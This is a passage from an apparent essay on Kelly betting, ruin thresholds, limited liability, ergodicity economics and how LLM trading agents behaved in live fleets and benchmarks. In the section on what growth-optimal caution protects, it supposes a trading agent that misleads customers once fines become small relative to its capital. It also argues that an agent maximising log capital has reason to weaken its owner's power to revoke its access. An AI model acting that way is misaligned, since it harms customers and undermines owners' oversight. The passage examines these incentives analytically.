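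Replacement also has to be worth its cost. *Optimal dividends and capital injection under dividend restrictions* (2019) studies an insurance company that can pay dividends only when its reserve is above a set barrier, and whose owner can put in new money when the reserve reaches zero. The owner should rescue the company every time if new money is cheap to provide and the barrier is low, but should let it fail if the barrier is above a critical level, because the dividends after a rescue would come too late to justify the cost.

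### A threshold under compounding capital

Many agents earn returns that compound and also risk ruin. A trading account may compound until a broker closes it, and a business simulation may end at bankruptcy. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines how adding a lower threshold to a compounding process changes the best stake.

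In the model, the agent picks one share of its capital at the start and stakes that share in every round. If its capital falls to the threshold *L* or below, the run stops and the agent is left with a smaller residual value *S*. The agent maximises the expected logarithm of its final capital. The model therefore assumes Kelly's criterion and is used to find what the threshold adds to it.

In continuous time, where capital moves smoothly and cannot jump, the threshold changes the agent's expected result by

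−*c* × *P* − *m* × *R*.

Here *c* is the logarithm of *L*/*S*, which measures how much the agent loses at the threshold, and *P* is the probability of reaching the threshold during the run. *m* is the growth rate, and *R* is the expected time lost because the run stops early. The first term is the loss from hitting the threshold, and the second is the growth the agent misses afterwards.

Both *P* and *R* increase with the stake. Growth peaks at the Kelly fraction, so staking slightly less gives up almost no growth but reduces both *P* and *R*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best stake is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever capital can reach the threshold within the run, for any run length and any residual value below *L*.

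The paper's benchmark is an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, for which the Kelly fraction is 10%. The run lasts 50 rounds, the threshold is 100 and the residual value is 10. Putting these numbers into the paper's formula gives a best stake of about 1% for an agent that starts with 120, about 4.5% for one that starts with 200, and almost the full 10% for one that starts with 1,000. For the agent that starts with 200, staking 4.5% instead of 10% reduces the chance of hitting the threshold from 22% to below 1%.

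Agents that start with 200 and with 1,000 have the same objective and differ only in their distance from the threshold. An observer who didn't know about the threshold might conclude that the agent staking 4.5% was unusually averse to risk. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that equals 1 for an agent that follows Kelly's rule, and a 4.5% stake would imply a value of about 2.2.

The best stake also depends on the length of the run, falling at first and then rising as the run gets longer. For an agent that starts with 200, the formula gives about 7% for 10 rounds, 4.5% for 50, 4.2% for 200 and 6% for an endless run. The stake falls at first because more rounds mean more chances to hit the threshold. It rises later because the loss from hitting the threshold can happen only once, while growth accumulates for as long as the run continues, so that loss hardly matters in a very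 long run. The stake for an endless run does not depend on the residual value, but it remains below the Kelly fraction because hitting the threshold still ends all future growth.

The model probably overstates how far an agent should cut its stake at the start, because it keeps the stake fixed throughout the run. A real agent could start with a larger stake and reduce it as it approached the threshold.

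### When someone else bears part of the loss

Zhang and colleagues also find an exception, in which a threshold makes the best stake larger than the Kelly fraction. This happens when capital moves in discrete steps and the residual value is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the residual value is 90. An agent with 105 that stakes 22% and loses would have about 82 left, but the model counts this as 90 because it is below the threshold. The agent therefore bears only part of the loss, but would have kept all of any gain.

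The incentive is clearest with one round left. If this agent stakes about 5% or more of its capital and loses, its capital falls to the threshold or below, and it ends with 90 however much it staked. The gain from winning keeps rising with the stake, so its best choice is to stake as much as it can. In the paper's calculations, which cover many rounds, stakes above the Kelly fraction are best only when capital is in a narrow range just above the threshold. That range widens as the residual value approaches the threshold. The effect disappears in continuous time, because capital that moves without jumps stops exactly at the threshold and never falls below the residual value.

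The authors compare this to limited liability, the legal rule that the owners of a company can lose what they put in but do not have to pay its remaining debts. They caution that their model has no creditor to absorb the difference. The delivery robot can supply one. Suppose that a replacement costs 2,000 points but an insurer pays all but 500. The owner earns 84.1 a trip on the direct route and prefers it to the safe one, although owner and insurer together earn only 69.1. (An insurer that noticed would raise its premium or insist on the safe route.)

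Research on companies supports the comparison. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet show in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* that even a risk-averse firm always takes more risk under limited liability than under full liability. Below a certain value, the firm "bets for resurrection" by investing as much as it can in the risky project. Radner and Shepp's firm does the opposite, becoming more careful as its reserve runs down, because its owners lose future dividends in a bankruptcy and have no debts to leave behind.

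*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who had married after the laws took effect. Banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. In the experiment in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann), the same people invested under both full and limited liability. Limited liability led them to invest more and affected how likely they thought the investment was to succeed.

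The effect is weaker when the decision-maker works under a contract. *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?* (2010) considers managers who must do costly research before choosing. Limited liability changes the best pay scheme to offer them, and under the new scheme they may take less risk than before.

Liability rules for AI agents could create the same incentives. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through limited-liability companies, which it calls "A-corps". The paper argues that limited liability would encourage people to use these companies, and that existing legal doctrines would still expose owners to some liability for the harm their agents cause. It also accepts that experience may show that owners should bear more of it. If an A-corp held little capital and its owner were not liable beyond that capital, an agent that maximised the owner's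 profit would have reason to take its largest risks when the company was closest to failure.

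## Does compounding by itself make caution rational?

Compounding alone gives an agent that maximises expected value no reason to hold back, although the risk of ruin does, because a ruined agent loses everything it could have earned later. In the coin toss, each unit of capital the agent stakes becomes 1.05 units on average, while each unit it holds back stays at 1. If the agent cares only about its expected final capital, it should stake everything on the last toss, and for the same reason on every toss before that, even though almost every long series of tosses then ends with its capital near zero.

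The economist Paul Samuelson pressed this objection against Kelly's followers for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he argued against the belief that an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at each step will, over a long sequence, come close to maximising expected utility. He accepted the theorems about the long run. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he granted that someone who bets by Kelly's rule will beat him "with odds that go to one", but denied that this was a reason to bet the same way.

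Suppose that one agent stakes everything and another stakes the Kelly fraction of 25% on the same tosses. After 100 rounds, the Kelly agent is ahead in about 96% of runs, but its rival's expected capital is 38 times as large. After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly agent is behind in fewer than one run in 20 million, and the rival's expected capital is about 6 quadrillion times as large. A longer run makes the Kelly agent's defeats rarer and also much bigger, so length alone cannot settle which agent chose better. That depends on how much a vast fortune is worth compared with a modest one. (If all that mattered was who usually ends up ahead, nobody would insure a house against fire, since most houses never burn down.)

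### Tastes between linear and logarithmic

The objection also applies to agents that value money less and less as they get richer. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two criteria for an investor who puts a share θ of wealth into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. The safe asset returns *r*, and the risky one has expected return μ and volatility σ. Let γ be the investor's coefficient of risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who values wealth linearly and 1 for someone who values its logarithm. An investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth should maximise

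*r* + (μ − *r*)θ − ½γσ²θ².

When γ is 1, this is the growth rate. Other values scale the variance drag up or down. The best share is (μ − *r*)/(γσ²), which matches the growth-maximising share only if γ is 1. This share does not depend on the length of the investment, so investing for longer does not move the investor closer to Kelly's rule. As γ approaches 0, the drag disappears, and the investor should borrow without limit.

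The coin toss gives the same pattern, except that the agent cannot stake more than it has.

| Value of final capital *W* | γ | Best share to stake each round | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 0 | 100% | −5.1% |
| √*W* | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| ln *W* | 1 | 25% | +0.6% |
| −1/*W* | 2 | 12.5% | +0.5% |

These shares are the same whether one round remains or a thousand. The square-root agent is risk-averse in the economists' sense, yet it should stake half its capital, which leaves the median run with no growth. It accepts this because of the gains in luckier runs. With 56 heads in 100 tosses, which is not especially rare, its capital grows more than 14-fold.

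Kelly's defenders have largely conceded the point. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls Samuelson's criticisms "theoretically correct", while recommending Kelly's rule and more cautious versions of it in practice. Samuelson argued that no number of bets is large enough to guarantee a good result, and Ziemba illustrates this with a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, repeated 1,000 times from a starting capital of 1,000. At the Kelly stake, median final capital is 17,269 and 166 runs grow more than 100-fold, but the worst run ends with 18. At half the Kelly stake, the median is 8,043, only one run grows more than 100-fold, and the worst ends with 145. Someone could reasonably prefer either stake, since the full stake has the higher median but leaves 13% of runs without a profit, compared with just under 5% for the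 half stake.

Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that the portfolio with the higher growth rate "does better" in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose it.

### The reply from ergodicity economics

Peters and Gell-Mann argue against starting from an expected value. They say it matters to a decision-maker only if the decision-maker belongs to a large group that shares its resources, or if the quantity is ergodic, so that its expected value also describes what happens to one individual over time. Neither condition holds for the agent in the coin toss, which has a single run and cannot collect money from parallel runs in which it got rich. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore propose to define rationality as maximising the growth of wealth over time, and see no need for a utility function.

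This is attractive in practice because an observer can check whether an agent's gains compound, but cannot directly observe how much the agent values a second million. Someone with enough freedom to choose the utility function can defend almost any bet. Peters complains in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that this arbitrariness "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour", and staking everything on the coin toss looks like a good example of such behaviour.

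But no agent plays infinitely many rounds either. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), which follows Peters's approach, describes a "guarantee" that the growth-maximising agent will end up richest, and derives it from the limit of infinite time. In 100 rounds of the coin toss at the Kelly stake, an agent's growth typically differs from the expected 0.6% a round by more than a percentage point. If an agent should ignore averages that it will never receive, it should ignore the infinite-time average too. Peters and Gell-Mann partly accept this, saying that their methods offer little insight into a bet after which the player will "drop dead". The methods therefore offer little guidance for an AI agent that makes one decision and then stops.

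### What the economists answered

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility never required anyone to receive an average. In any uncertain decision, including one made only once, a person compares possible outcomes, weights each by its probability, and then gets just one of them. The classic justifications of expected utility start from rules for consistent choice and do not mention parallel worlds or repetition. On this view, Peters's own theory needs ergodicity but expected utility does not.

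Their counterexample compares two processes that each run for three rounds from a starting wealth of 10,000 dollars. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a small fraction of a cent. Process B usually multiplies wealth by 10, but each round has a one in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. More than 99.9% of the time, B ends with 10 million dollars. Practically everyone would choose B, even though A has the higher growth rate because B's rare disaster dominates its average logarithm.

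Three rounds are not a long run, and B will almost certainly meet its disaster if it continues for 100,000 rounds, but A will have nothing worth having left long before then. The example also shows that the logarithm falls without limit as capital approaches zero. This feature has little to do with time, and it means that an agent that maximises expected log capital will refuse any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and however large the reward.

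Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, calls the growth rate a surrogate. Maximising it serves some goals well and others badly, so an agent has to know its goal to judge whether the surrogate is useful. Ford and Kay (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They describe ergodicity economics as the older advice to maximise growth "with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology.

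Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Peters, responded in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*. They say that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and that uncertainty is in fact large in the cases it covers. They also point to laboratory experiments in which their predictions differ from those of expected utility theory, and to conditions in which theirs do better. Ford and Kay wrote in a 2024 rejoinder that Hulme and colleagues had misread their paper and had not answered their criticism.

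Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience on the grounds that it makes hardly any testable predictions. Experiments on how people behave are relevant to that charge, but they don't answer Samuelson, who was asking what a person with given tastes should do. Even if every participant in an experiment maximised growth, an agent with a linear objective would not be making a mistake by staking everything. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ford says that anyone who uses ergodicity economics to make ethical decisions still needs a positive justification for it, beyond escaping the paradoxes of expected value.

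### Can ergodicity select a goal?

Peters's procedure derives the logarithm from the way gains repeat, but this does not by itself supply that justification, because many quantities in the coin toss are ergodic. For example, a function that assigns the number 7 to every level of wealth never changes value, so its average change is zero both over time and across runs. An agent that maximised this average would be indifferent between all stakes.

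Requiring more wealth to score higher rules out the constant function, but other ergodic quantities remain. One is the percentage gained or lost each round. For an agent that stakes everything, this is +50% or −40% at any level of wealth, and its average tends to 5% both along a single run and across many runs. An agent that maximised this average would stake everything and lose nearly all its money.

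One reply is that percentage returns should not be added up, because their sum does not show how much capital grew over a run, while the sum of changes in the logarithm of capital does. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithm if the aim is for a typical long run to end with as much capital as possible. That aim is an extra premise that does not follow from ergodicity, though ergodicity helps an agent that has the aim calculate the best stake.

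Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, makes the premise explicit by working out which axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy for it to maximise long-run growth. Four of them resemble those of ordinary expected utility theory. The agent can rank all wealth processes consistently, no process is so good or bad that a tiny share of it overwhelms everything else, mixing two processes with the same third one does not reverse their order, and more wealth is better. (The rule about mixing is demanding here, because Lawson mixes processes like assets in a portfolio. Someone who prefers asset A to asset B must also prefer A with C to B with C, even if C rises whenever B falls.)

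Lawson notes that these four axioms still allow a wide range of utility functions. A fifth, the "ergodicity axiom", removes this freedom by requiring the agent to prefer whichever process has the higher long-run growth rate after a suitable transformation. The axioms therefore include the goal that Samuelson refused to accept. Lawson acknowledges this, writing that the normative case is easy because all agents are assumed to want growth. Lawson also acknowledges the criticism that the theory takes time to infinity although "life is pre-asymptotic".

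### Is Kelly's rule only logarithmic utility?

Bettors and programmers argue about the same question in online forums, usually with the example of a gambler who values money linearly and has a 60% chance of doubling each stake and a 40% chance of losing it. The best argument for Kelly concerns a game with no fixed end. Betting everything once more always raises the gambler's expected money, so the gambler never stops and is certain to go broke eventually. If the casino closed after 100 rounds, the gambler would have positive expected winnings. But a sound policy shouldn't improve because someone else imposes a limit that the gambler could have adopted voluntarily.

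The critics answer that a Kelly bettor in this game also always has a reason to play another round, and so never gets to spend anything. The problem arises because the game never ends. If the number of rounds is fixed, a gambler who values money linearly stakes everything and almost certainly goes broke, but has nothing to regret, because the tiny chance of an enormous fortune justified the bet by the gambler's own standards. Anyone who finds this absurd does not value money linearly.

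The critics have the stronger argument, but the expected value must be calculated over the whole game. Suppose the gambler starts with 25 dollars, can play 300 rounds, and cannot keep more than 250 dollars. Staking everything each time is now a terrible plan even for someone who wants only the highest expected winnings. The best first stake is about 2 dollars, compared with the Kelly stake of 5, and playing optimally earns an average of 246.61 dollars, against 238.04 for Kelly's rule. Because 300 rounds leave plenty of time to reach the limit, the gambler has little to gain by betting more to get there sooner. The cap and the danger of going broke make caution rational here, even though the gambler isn't maximizing the logarithm of wealth.

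Kelly's rule and logarithmic utility also differ outside the compounding case. Consider an agent that has 150 and faces a single coin toss that wins 50 or loses 40. With logarithmic utility, it refuses, because losing would reduce its utility more than winning would increase it. A growth-maximising agent's choice depends on how the toss will repeat. It accepts if the amounts stay fixed as its wealth changes and it can always cover its losses, but refuses if the amounts scale in proportion to its wealth.

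### Goals for an AI agent

A person's taste for risk is more or less given, but a developer or owner can choose an AI agent's by choosing its objective. A trading agent that maximises expected reward should stake everything on the coin toss if the developer rewards its final balance. If the developer instead rewards the logarithm of the balance, the agent should stake 25%, even though the account, the market and the degree of compounding are the same.

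More compounding doesn't make the agent with the linear reward more cautious. Each additional round increases the expected capital of an agent that stakes everything by a further 3.7% relative to a Kelly agent's. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation*, which models how the distribution of a bettor's possible fortunes drifts and spreads, likewise finds that staking everything yields the highest mean, or staking more than everything if the bettor can borrow.

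Caution therefore makes sense only if the owner wants something other than the highest mean. The owner might want long-run growth, or might place a value on capital that rises slowly enough as capital grows. Someone who judges a strategy by its median result should also choose the Kelly fraction in the 100-round coin toss. Maximizing the chance of success can favor small or large stakes, depending on what counts as success. An agent that only needs to finish ahead should stake very little. If it needs to multiply its capital by ten within 100 rounds, staking the Kelly fraction of 25% requires 58 heads and succeeds in 6.7% of runs. Staking 50% requires 56 heads and succeeds in 13.6%, and no other fixed share does better. An ambitious target with a deadline therefore favors stakes well above the Kelly fraction, even if the owner says the goal is long-run growth.

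The time available matters too. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the logarithmic strategy can be almost sure to win within a moderate number of rounds when risk is low, but that this can take a very long time for risky bets such as business ventures.

### What growth-optimal caution protects

An agent that maximises growth is cautious in order to protect its own capital, so a loss to a customer or a bystander counts only if it also reduces that capital. Peters and Gell-Mann restrict their analysis to cases where everything except monetary wealth can be disregarded. That is reasonable for a theory of gambles, but it leaves out most of what people mean when they ask an AI agent to be careful.

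Suppose a trading agent could raise its growth rate by 0.1 percentage points a round by misleading its customers, but would face a 5% chance each round of a fine of 1,000. If the agent has 10,000, the fine would take a tenth of its capital, and the risk lowers its growth by about 0.5 points a round, so it stays honest. If it has one million, the same risk lowers its growth by only 0.005 points, so it misleads them. Neither calculation includes the customers' losses. An agent that maximised expected profit would make the same two choices, so replacing that goal with Kelly's gives the customers no extra protection here.

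Maximising growth also favours accumulation over spending. If the owner of a Kelly agent withdraws 1% of the balance every round, a balance that would have grown by 0.6% a round shrinks by about 0.4% instead. The withdrawals count as losses under the growth criterion, whatever the owner buys with the money. Doctor and colleagues object that people want to spend along the way, for example while raising children, and that a single growth factor cannot describe such a plan. Toda doubts that the growth rule has an answer for an investor who lives for three periods, earns an income and has to decide how much to consume in each. Taken on its own, the rule implies that the investor should consume as little as possible.

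The logarithm also has no upper limit. Each doubling of capital adds as much value as the last, so an agent that values log capital always has a reason to acquire more. The logarithm also makes losing everything infinitely bad, and an agent that took this literally would give up almost anything to remove a slight chance of total loss. If its capital is an account or system access that the owner can revoke, the owner's power to revoke it is one source of that chance, and the agent has a reason to weaken that power.

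## Do trading agents have compounding returns?

An agent that manages a trading account is the clearest case of compounding among AI agents. It carries its balance from one trade to the next, and if it stakes a fixed share of that balance on each trade, losing 10% of the balance makes the next trade 10% smaller. Many accounts offer *leverage*, which lets the agent take a position larger than the capital it puts up. An agent that puts up $1,000 as collateral for a $5,000 position has a leverage of 5. A 4% rise in the price adds 20% to the collateral, and a 20% fall uses it up.

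### How closely do real accounts fit?

DX Research Group, which builds trading agents on large language models, ran two fleets of them in 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues explain the design of the first fleet in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) and report how both fleets behaved in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026).

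The first fleet had 3,505 vaults, which are accounts that users funded with real ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. For 21 days in February and March, an agent in each vault traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends on popularity rather than an underlying business. Users set the trade size on a five-step slider, which ranged from about 2% of the agent's available ETH per purchase to about 95%. Because stakes rose and fell with the balance and the agents could not withdraw their profits, returns came close to compounding fully.

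Owners could interrupt the compounding by adding ETH or withdrawing whatever the agent had not invested. As with the account capped at 100, withdrawing gains leaves the Kelly fraction roughly the right stake, but topping up the account after every loss does not. The small market also limited compounding. All the agents traded in the same 12 pools of tokens, often buying the same token within the same hour, and large purchases drive up the price. A vault that had grown a hundredfold could not have repeated its early trades at the new scale.

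In a deeper market, the ceiling may be too high to matter. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents trade large US stocks and no order may exceed 1% of a stock's average daily volume. For a stock that trades an average of $1 billion a day, the limit is $10 million, which is 100 times each agent's starting capital of $100,000.

In a trading contest, returns stop compounding on a fixed date. In the first season of Alpha Arena, six language models each traded $10,000 of real money until 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 MAX to $4,126 for GPT-5. If only the ranking counts, maximizing growth is also the wrong aim. Suppose an agent with $9,000 trails a leader with $12,000 on the last day. A fair even-money bet of slightly more than $3,000 gives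 it a 50% chance of finishing first, while a smaller bet can't put it ahead. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), AI trading arenas tend to run for short periods, perhaps because the agents mostly lose money.

Margin rules determine how much of an account a leveraged trade puts at risk. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) distinguishes isolated margin, where the trader posts separate collateral for positions in different assets, from cross-margin, where one pool of collateral backs them all. The second fleet used isolated margin on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. If the price moves too far against a position, the exchange liquidates it, meaning it forces the position closed. In a last-resort liquidation, Hyperliquid takes an isolated position and its collateral but leaves the rest of the account alone, while a trader who has only cross-margin positions loses the whole account.

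Isolation limits each loss without stopping the compounding. An agent that starts with $10,000 and puts 10% of its current balance behind each trade still has $3,487 after losing its whole stake ten times in a row. If it puts up a fixed $1,000 each time, its losses add, and the same ten trades leave it with nothing.

### What happened to the two fleets

The median vault in the first fleet returned 0.492 times what its owner had put in, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit, while owners as a group withdrew 92% of what they deposited (4,589 of 4,984 ETH). Compounding alone can produce such a gap between the median and the total. After eight fair even-money bets of 40% of capital each, mean capital is unchanged but median capital has halved. The gap could also arise if some vaults gained what others lost, and large vaults may have fared differently from small ones. The totals don't show how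 much each of these contributed.

The second fleet traded about 100 perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Users created between 500 and 599 agents from June to August 2026, and roughly 100 were active at a time. Most accounts started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Six users also traded with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000, and the results below combine both kinds of account.

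Simulated money changes the answer to the structural test because the agent's balance still compounds, but its owner loses nothing when that balance shrinks. The simulation was also lenient. Orders never moved the price against the agent, and losing positions stayed open until about half as much collateral was left as the real exchange would have required, so real accounts would have had more liquidations.

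Even so, the fleet lost about $217,000 after fees between 8 June and 26 July. In a four-day comparison in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. Of 6,400 positions that the fleet closed by late July, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation. These accounted for 74% of the gross loss (before subtracting any gains).

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

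Barton and colleagues sorted those 6,400 positions into six equal groups by how much the price had fluctuated over the previous 24 hours. The median leverage was 5.0 in every group.

| Volatility per hour | Median leverage | Liquidation rate | Median return per trade | Variance drag per day at a leverage of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | 0.7% | −0.11% | 0.3% |
| 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.2% | −0.34% | 0.7% |
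| 0.70% | 5.0 | 4.6% | −0.45% | 1.5% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | 3.9% | −0.49% | 2.6% |
| 1.22% | 5.0 | 3.6% | −0.55% | 4.5% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | 4.3% | −0.98% | 9.2% |

The last column applies the drag formula, ½ × leverage² × variance, to an agent that holds its leverage at 5 all day. In the calmest group, an hour's drag is ½ × 25 × 0.00308², or about 0.012% of the collateral. In the most volatile group, it is ½ × 25 × 0.01752², or about 0.38%. Volatility is 5.7 times as high there, and drag rises with the square of volatility, so the same leverage reduces growth by about 32 times as much. A leverage of 5 could maximise growth in both groups only if the edge were also 32 times as large in the more volatile one.

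These percentages are shares of the collateral. Because the agents use isolated margin, the drag on the whole account is much smaller. In the wildest group, the median position was worth $5,000, half of a $10,000 account. If an agent held only that position, the drag on its account would be about 0.09% a day. In mid-August the median agent's positions came to less than a tenth of its account, so the drag was negligible. Variance drag on the account therefore explains very little of the fleet's losses.

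Liquidation is the larger danger. At a leverage of 5, a price fall of about 20% uses up the collateral. That is 13 times the typical daily price move in the least volatile group, but only a little over twice the typical move in the most volatile. Yet the liquidation rate stops rising after the third group, so volatility explains only part of it. How users configured their agents explains another part. Agents that followed a momentum strategy, which buys whatever has been rising, and traded at the maximum frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings was liquidated.

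The settings also largely determined leverage. Each step on the risk slider raised it by about 0.4, and agents mostly followed any figure that users wrote into their instructions. To make agents more careful, the laboratory required them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. They stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but took positions of the same size anyway. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, against 1.2% for the rest. Barton and colleagues think that agents that state the distance usually already intend to trade aggressively. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it doesn't show that stating the distance caused more liquidations.

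### Agents that could borrow but did not

Wang's benchmark tests six models from four companies on three replayed periods of the US stock market, from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Every fifth trading day, the agent sees prices and news and decides what share of its account to put into each stock, which comes to about 50 decisions in a run. It keeps its gains and receives no new money, so its returns have a compounding structure.

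In another 54 runs, three models traded a shorter list of stocks and index funds with different types of account. One type allowed positions worth up to twice the agent's capital, as stated in the prompt, but no model borrowed. Exposure once reached 125% of capital, but only because prices moved between decisions. On average, agents with this type of account held positions worth 47% of their capital.

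An agent can avoid debt without following Kelly's rule. In Peters's illustrative market, growth peaks at a leverage of 1.54. An agent with a leverage of 0.47 would get only about half of the extra growth available. Someone who wanted it to maximise growth would tell it to hold more stock.

Owners can change an agent's exposure with a sentence in the prompt. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed to keep at least 30% of its capital in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. Its share in stocks was on average 30 percentage points lower than in matching runs without the rule, and its largest fall from a peak was 9 points smaller. Requiring it to always keep half its capital in cash raised returns by 24 points in the falling market of 2022 but cut them by 25 points in 2020, when prices crashed and then recovered. Neither rule measurably changed the average return over the three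 periods or led the agent to choose better stocks. Telling an agent how much to hold worked here, but the second fleet's instruction to calculate the danger did not.

### A market built to compound

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tests Kelly's mathematics in a setting designed to satisfy its conditions. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet on the state of a toy world made of three random bits. The market is *parimutuel*, meaning that all bets go into one pool, and those who bet on the correct state share it in proportion to how much they bet on that state. In the basic model, each agent bets all its capital every round, dividing it among the possible states in proportion to the probability it gives each one. It withdraws no money and receives none beyond its winnings.

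Suppose agent *a* puts a share *b*ₐ of its capital on the state that turns out to be correct, and the average share across agents, weighted equally, is *B*. Then *a*'s capital is multiplied by *b*ₐ/*B*, and its growth rate is the average of ln *b*ₐ − ln *B*. The ln *B* term is the same for every agent, so it cancels when one agent's growth rate is subtracted from another's. The difference depends only on how much probability each agent gave to the correct state.

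For example, suppose one agent reads a bit perfectly and another uses a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. The first puts all its capital on the correct value, so the logarithm of the share it places there is ln 1 = 0. The second puts 90% on the value its sensor shows and 10% on the other, so its average logarithm is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325. The logarithm of the first agent's capital therefore grows faster by 0.325 a round. This equals the difference in their information, which is 0.693 nats for the perfect reading and 0.368 nats for the noisy one. At that rate, the ratio of their capitals rises more than 400,000-fold in 40 rounds.

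Qian asked the agents for their probabilities under four arrangements of signals and calculated the growth those probabilities would produce. For every pair of agents, the difference in growth matched the difference in information to within 0.046 nats, inside the 0.05 limit Qian had set beforehand. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the growth and information figures come from the same stated probabilities and must agree if the agent applies the rules of probability exactly. The result mainly shows that the model turned its signals into accurate probabilities.

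A live version gives more independent evidence. Three agents observed the same bit, one perfectly and two through noisy sensors, and chose their own bets for 40 rounds. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect reading ended with at least 99.9% of the capital, as the theory predicts.

In a second live market, two agents with identical signals should have kept equal capital, but in two of the four usable runs they drifted apart, in one case to 75% and 25% of their combined capital. Qian attributes this to all-in betting, because a single round in which the agents bet differently can cause a loss that the unlucky one cannot recover. The experiment covers one model in a tiny world, but it is evidence that Kelly's mathematics can describe AI agents in a market designed so that returns compound.

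### What the growth argument adds without an edge

The better-informed agents in Qian's market had an edge by design. For most other bets, an agent first has to find out whether it has an edge, because that determines whether the growth argument adds anything to ordinary expected value.

| Situation | To raise expected value | To raise growth |
|---|---|---|
| Negative edge | Do not bet | Do not bet |
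| No edge, but some risk | Any stake is equally good | Do not bet |
| Positive edge, stake below the Kelly fraction | Stake more | Stake more |
| Positive edge, stake above the Kelly fraction | Stake more | Stake less |

The two aims conflict only in the last row. For example, in Peters's illustrative market, the safe asset pays 5% a year. An investor who puts all their capital into the market at a leverage of 5 has an expected return of 30% a year, but long-run growth of about −10.5%.

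The second fleet belongs in the first row. It lost $148,000 before fees, so its trades themselves lost money on average. Liquidations accounted for 74% of the total losses across all accounts. They therefore lowered the average result, so an agent that cared only about expected profit would have had reason to avoid them.

Better risk control would have reduced these losses. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from positions that had ended in liquidation. But none of the 16 exit rules they tested was profitable, and the best still lost about 0.1% per position.

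Fees alone can produce a compounding loss, even if prices don't change. The first fleet paid 2.3% on every swap, so buying a token and selling it at the same price cost about 4.5%. An agent that did this 15 times with its whole balance would be certain to lose half its capital. If it correctly predicted a 1% price rise each time but left out the fees, it would calculate a positive edge while losing about 3.6% on each purchase and sale. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 80 studies of trading systems, found that only 47 explicitly included transaction costs.

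An edge can also come from a model remembering past events. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested agents on 598 company earnings announcements. No agent earned significantly more than simpler control strategies after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, 4 of 34 variants appeared to have an edge, but all four had seen the companies' real names, which could have helped the models recall what happened next. An agent that put such an edge into Kelly's formula would calculate a positive stake for a bet it should refuse.

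Wang's agents had no measurable edge in choosing stocks either. Wang measured their *alpha*, the return beyond what the same exposure to the market and common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year.

Holding the market is a different bet from choosing stocks, and it may have its own edge, since investors usually expect stocks to return more than cash. Compounding does affect how much of the market an agent should hold. But with the figures from Peters's illustrative market, the optimal leverage is 1.54, and an agent with a leverage of 2, the most Wang's account allowed, would grow its wealth only about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than at that optimum.

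## Do agents that run a business for months have compounding returns?

A business's returns compound only while a lack of cash limits its sales. A trading agent in a deep market can usually double its position when its capital doubles, but a shop with twice as much money doesn't get twice as many customers.

### When cash stops being the limit

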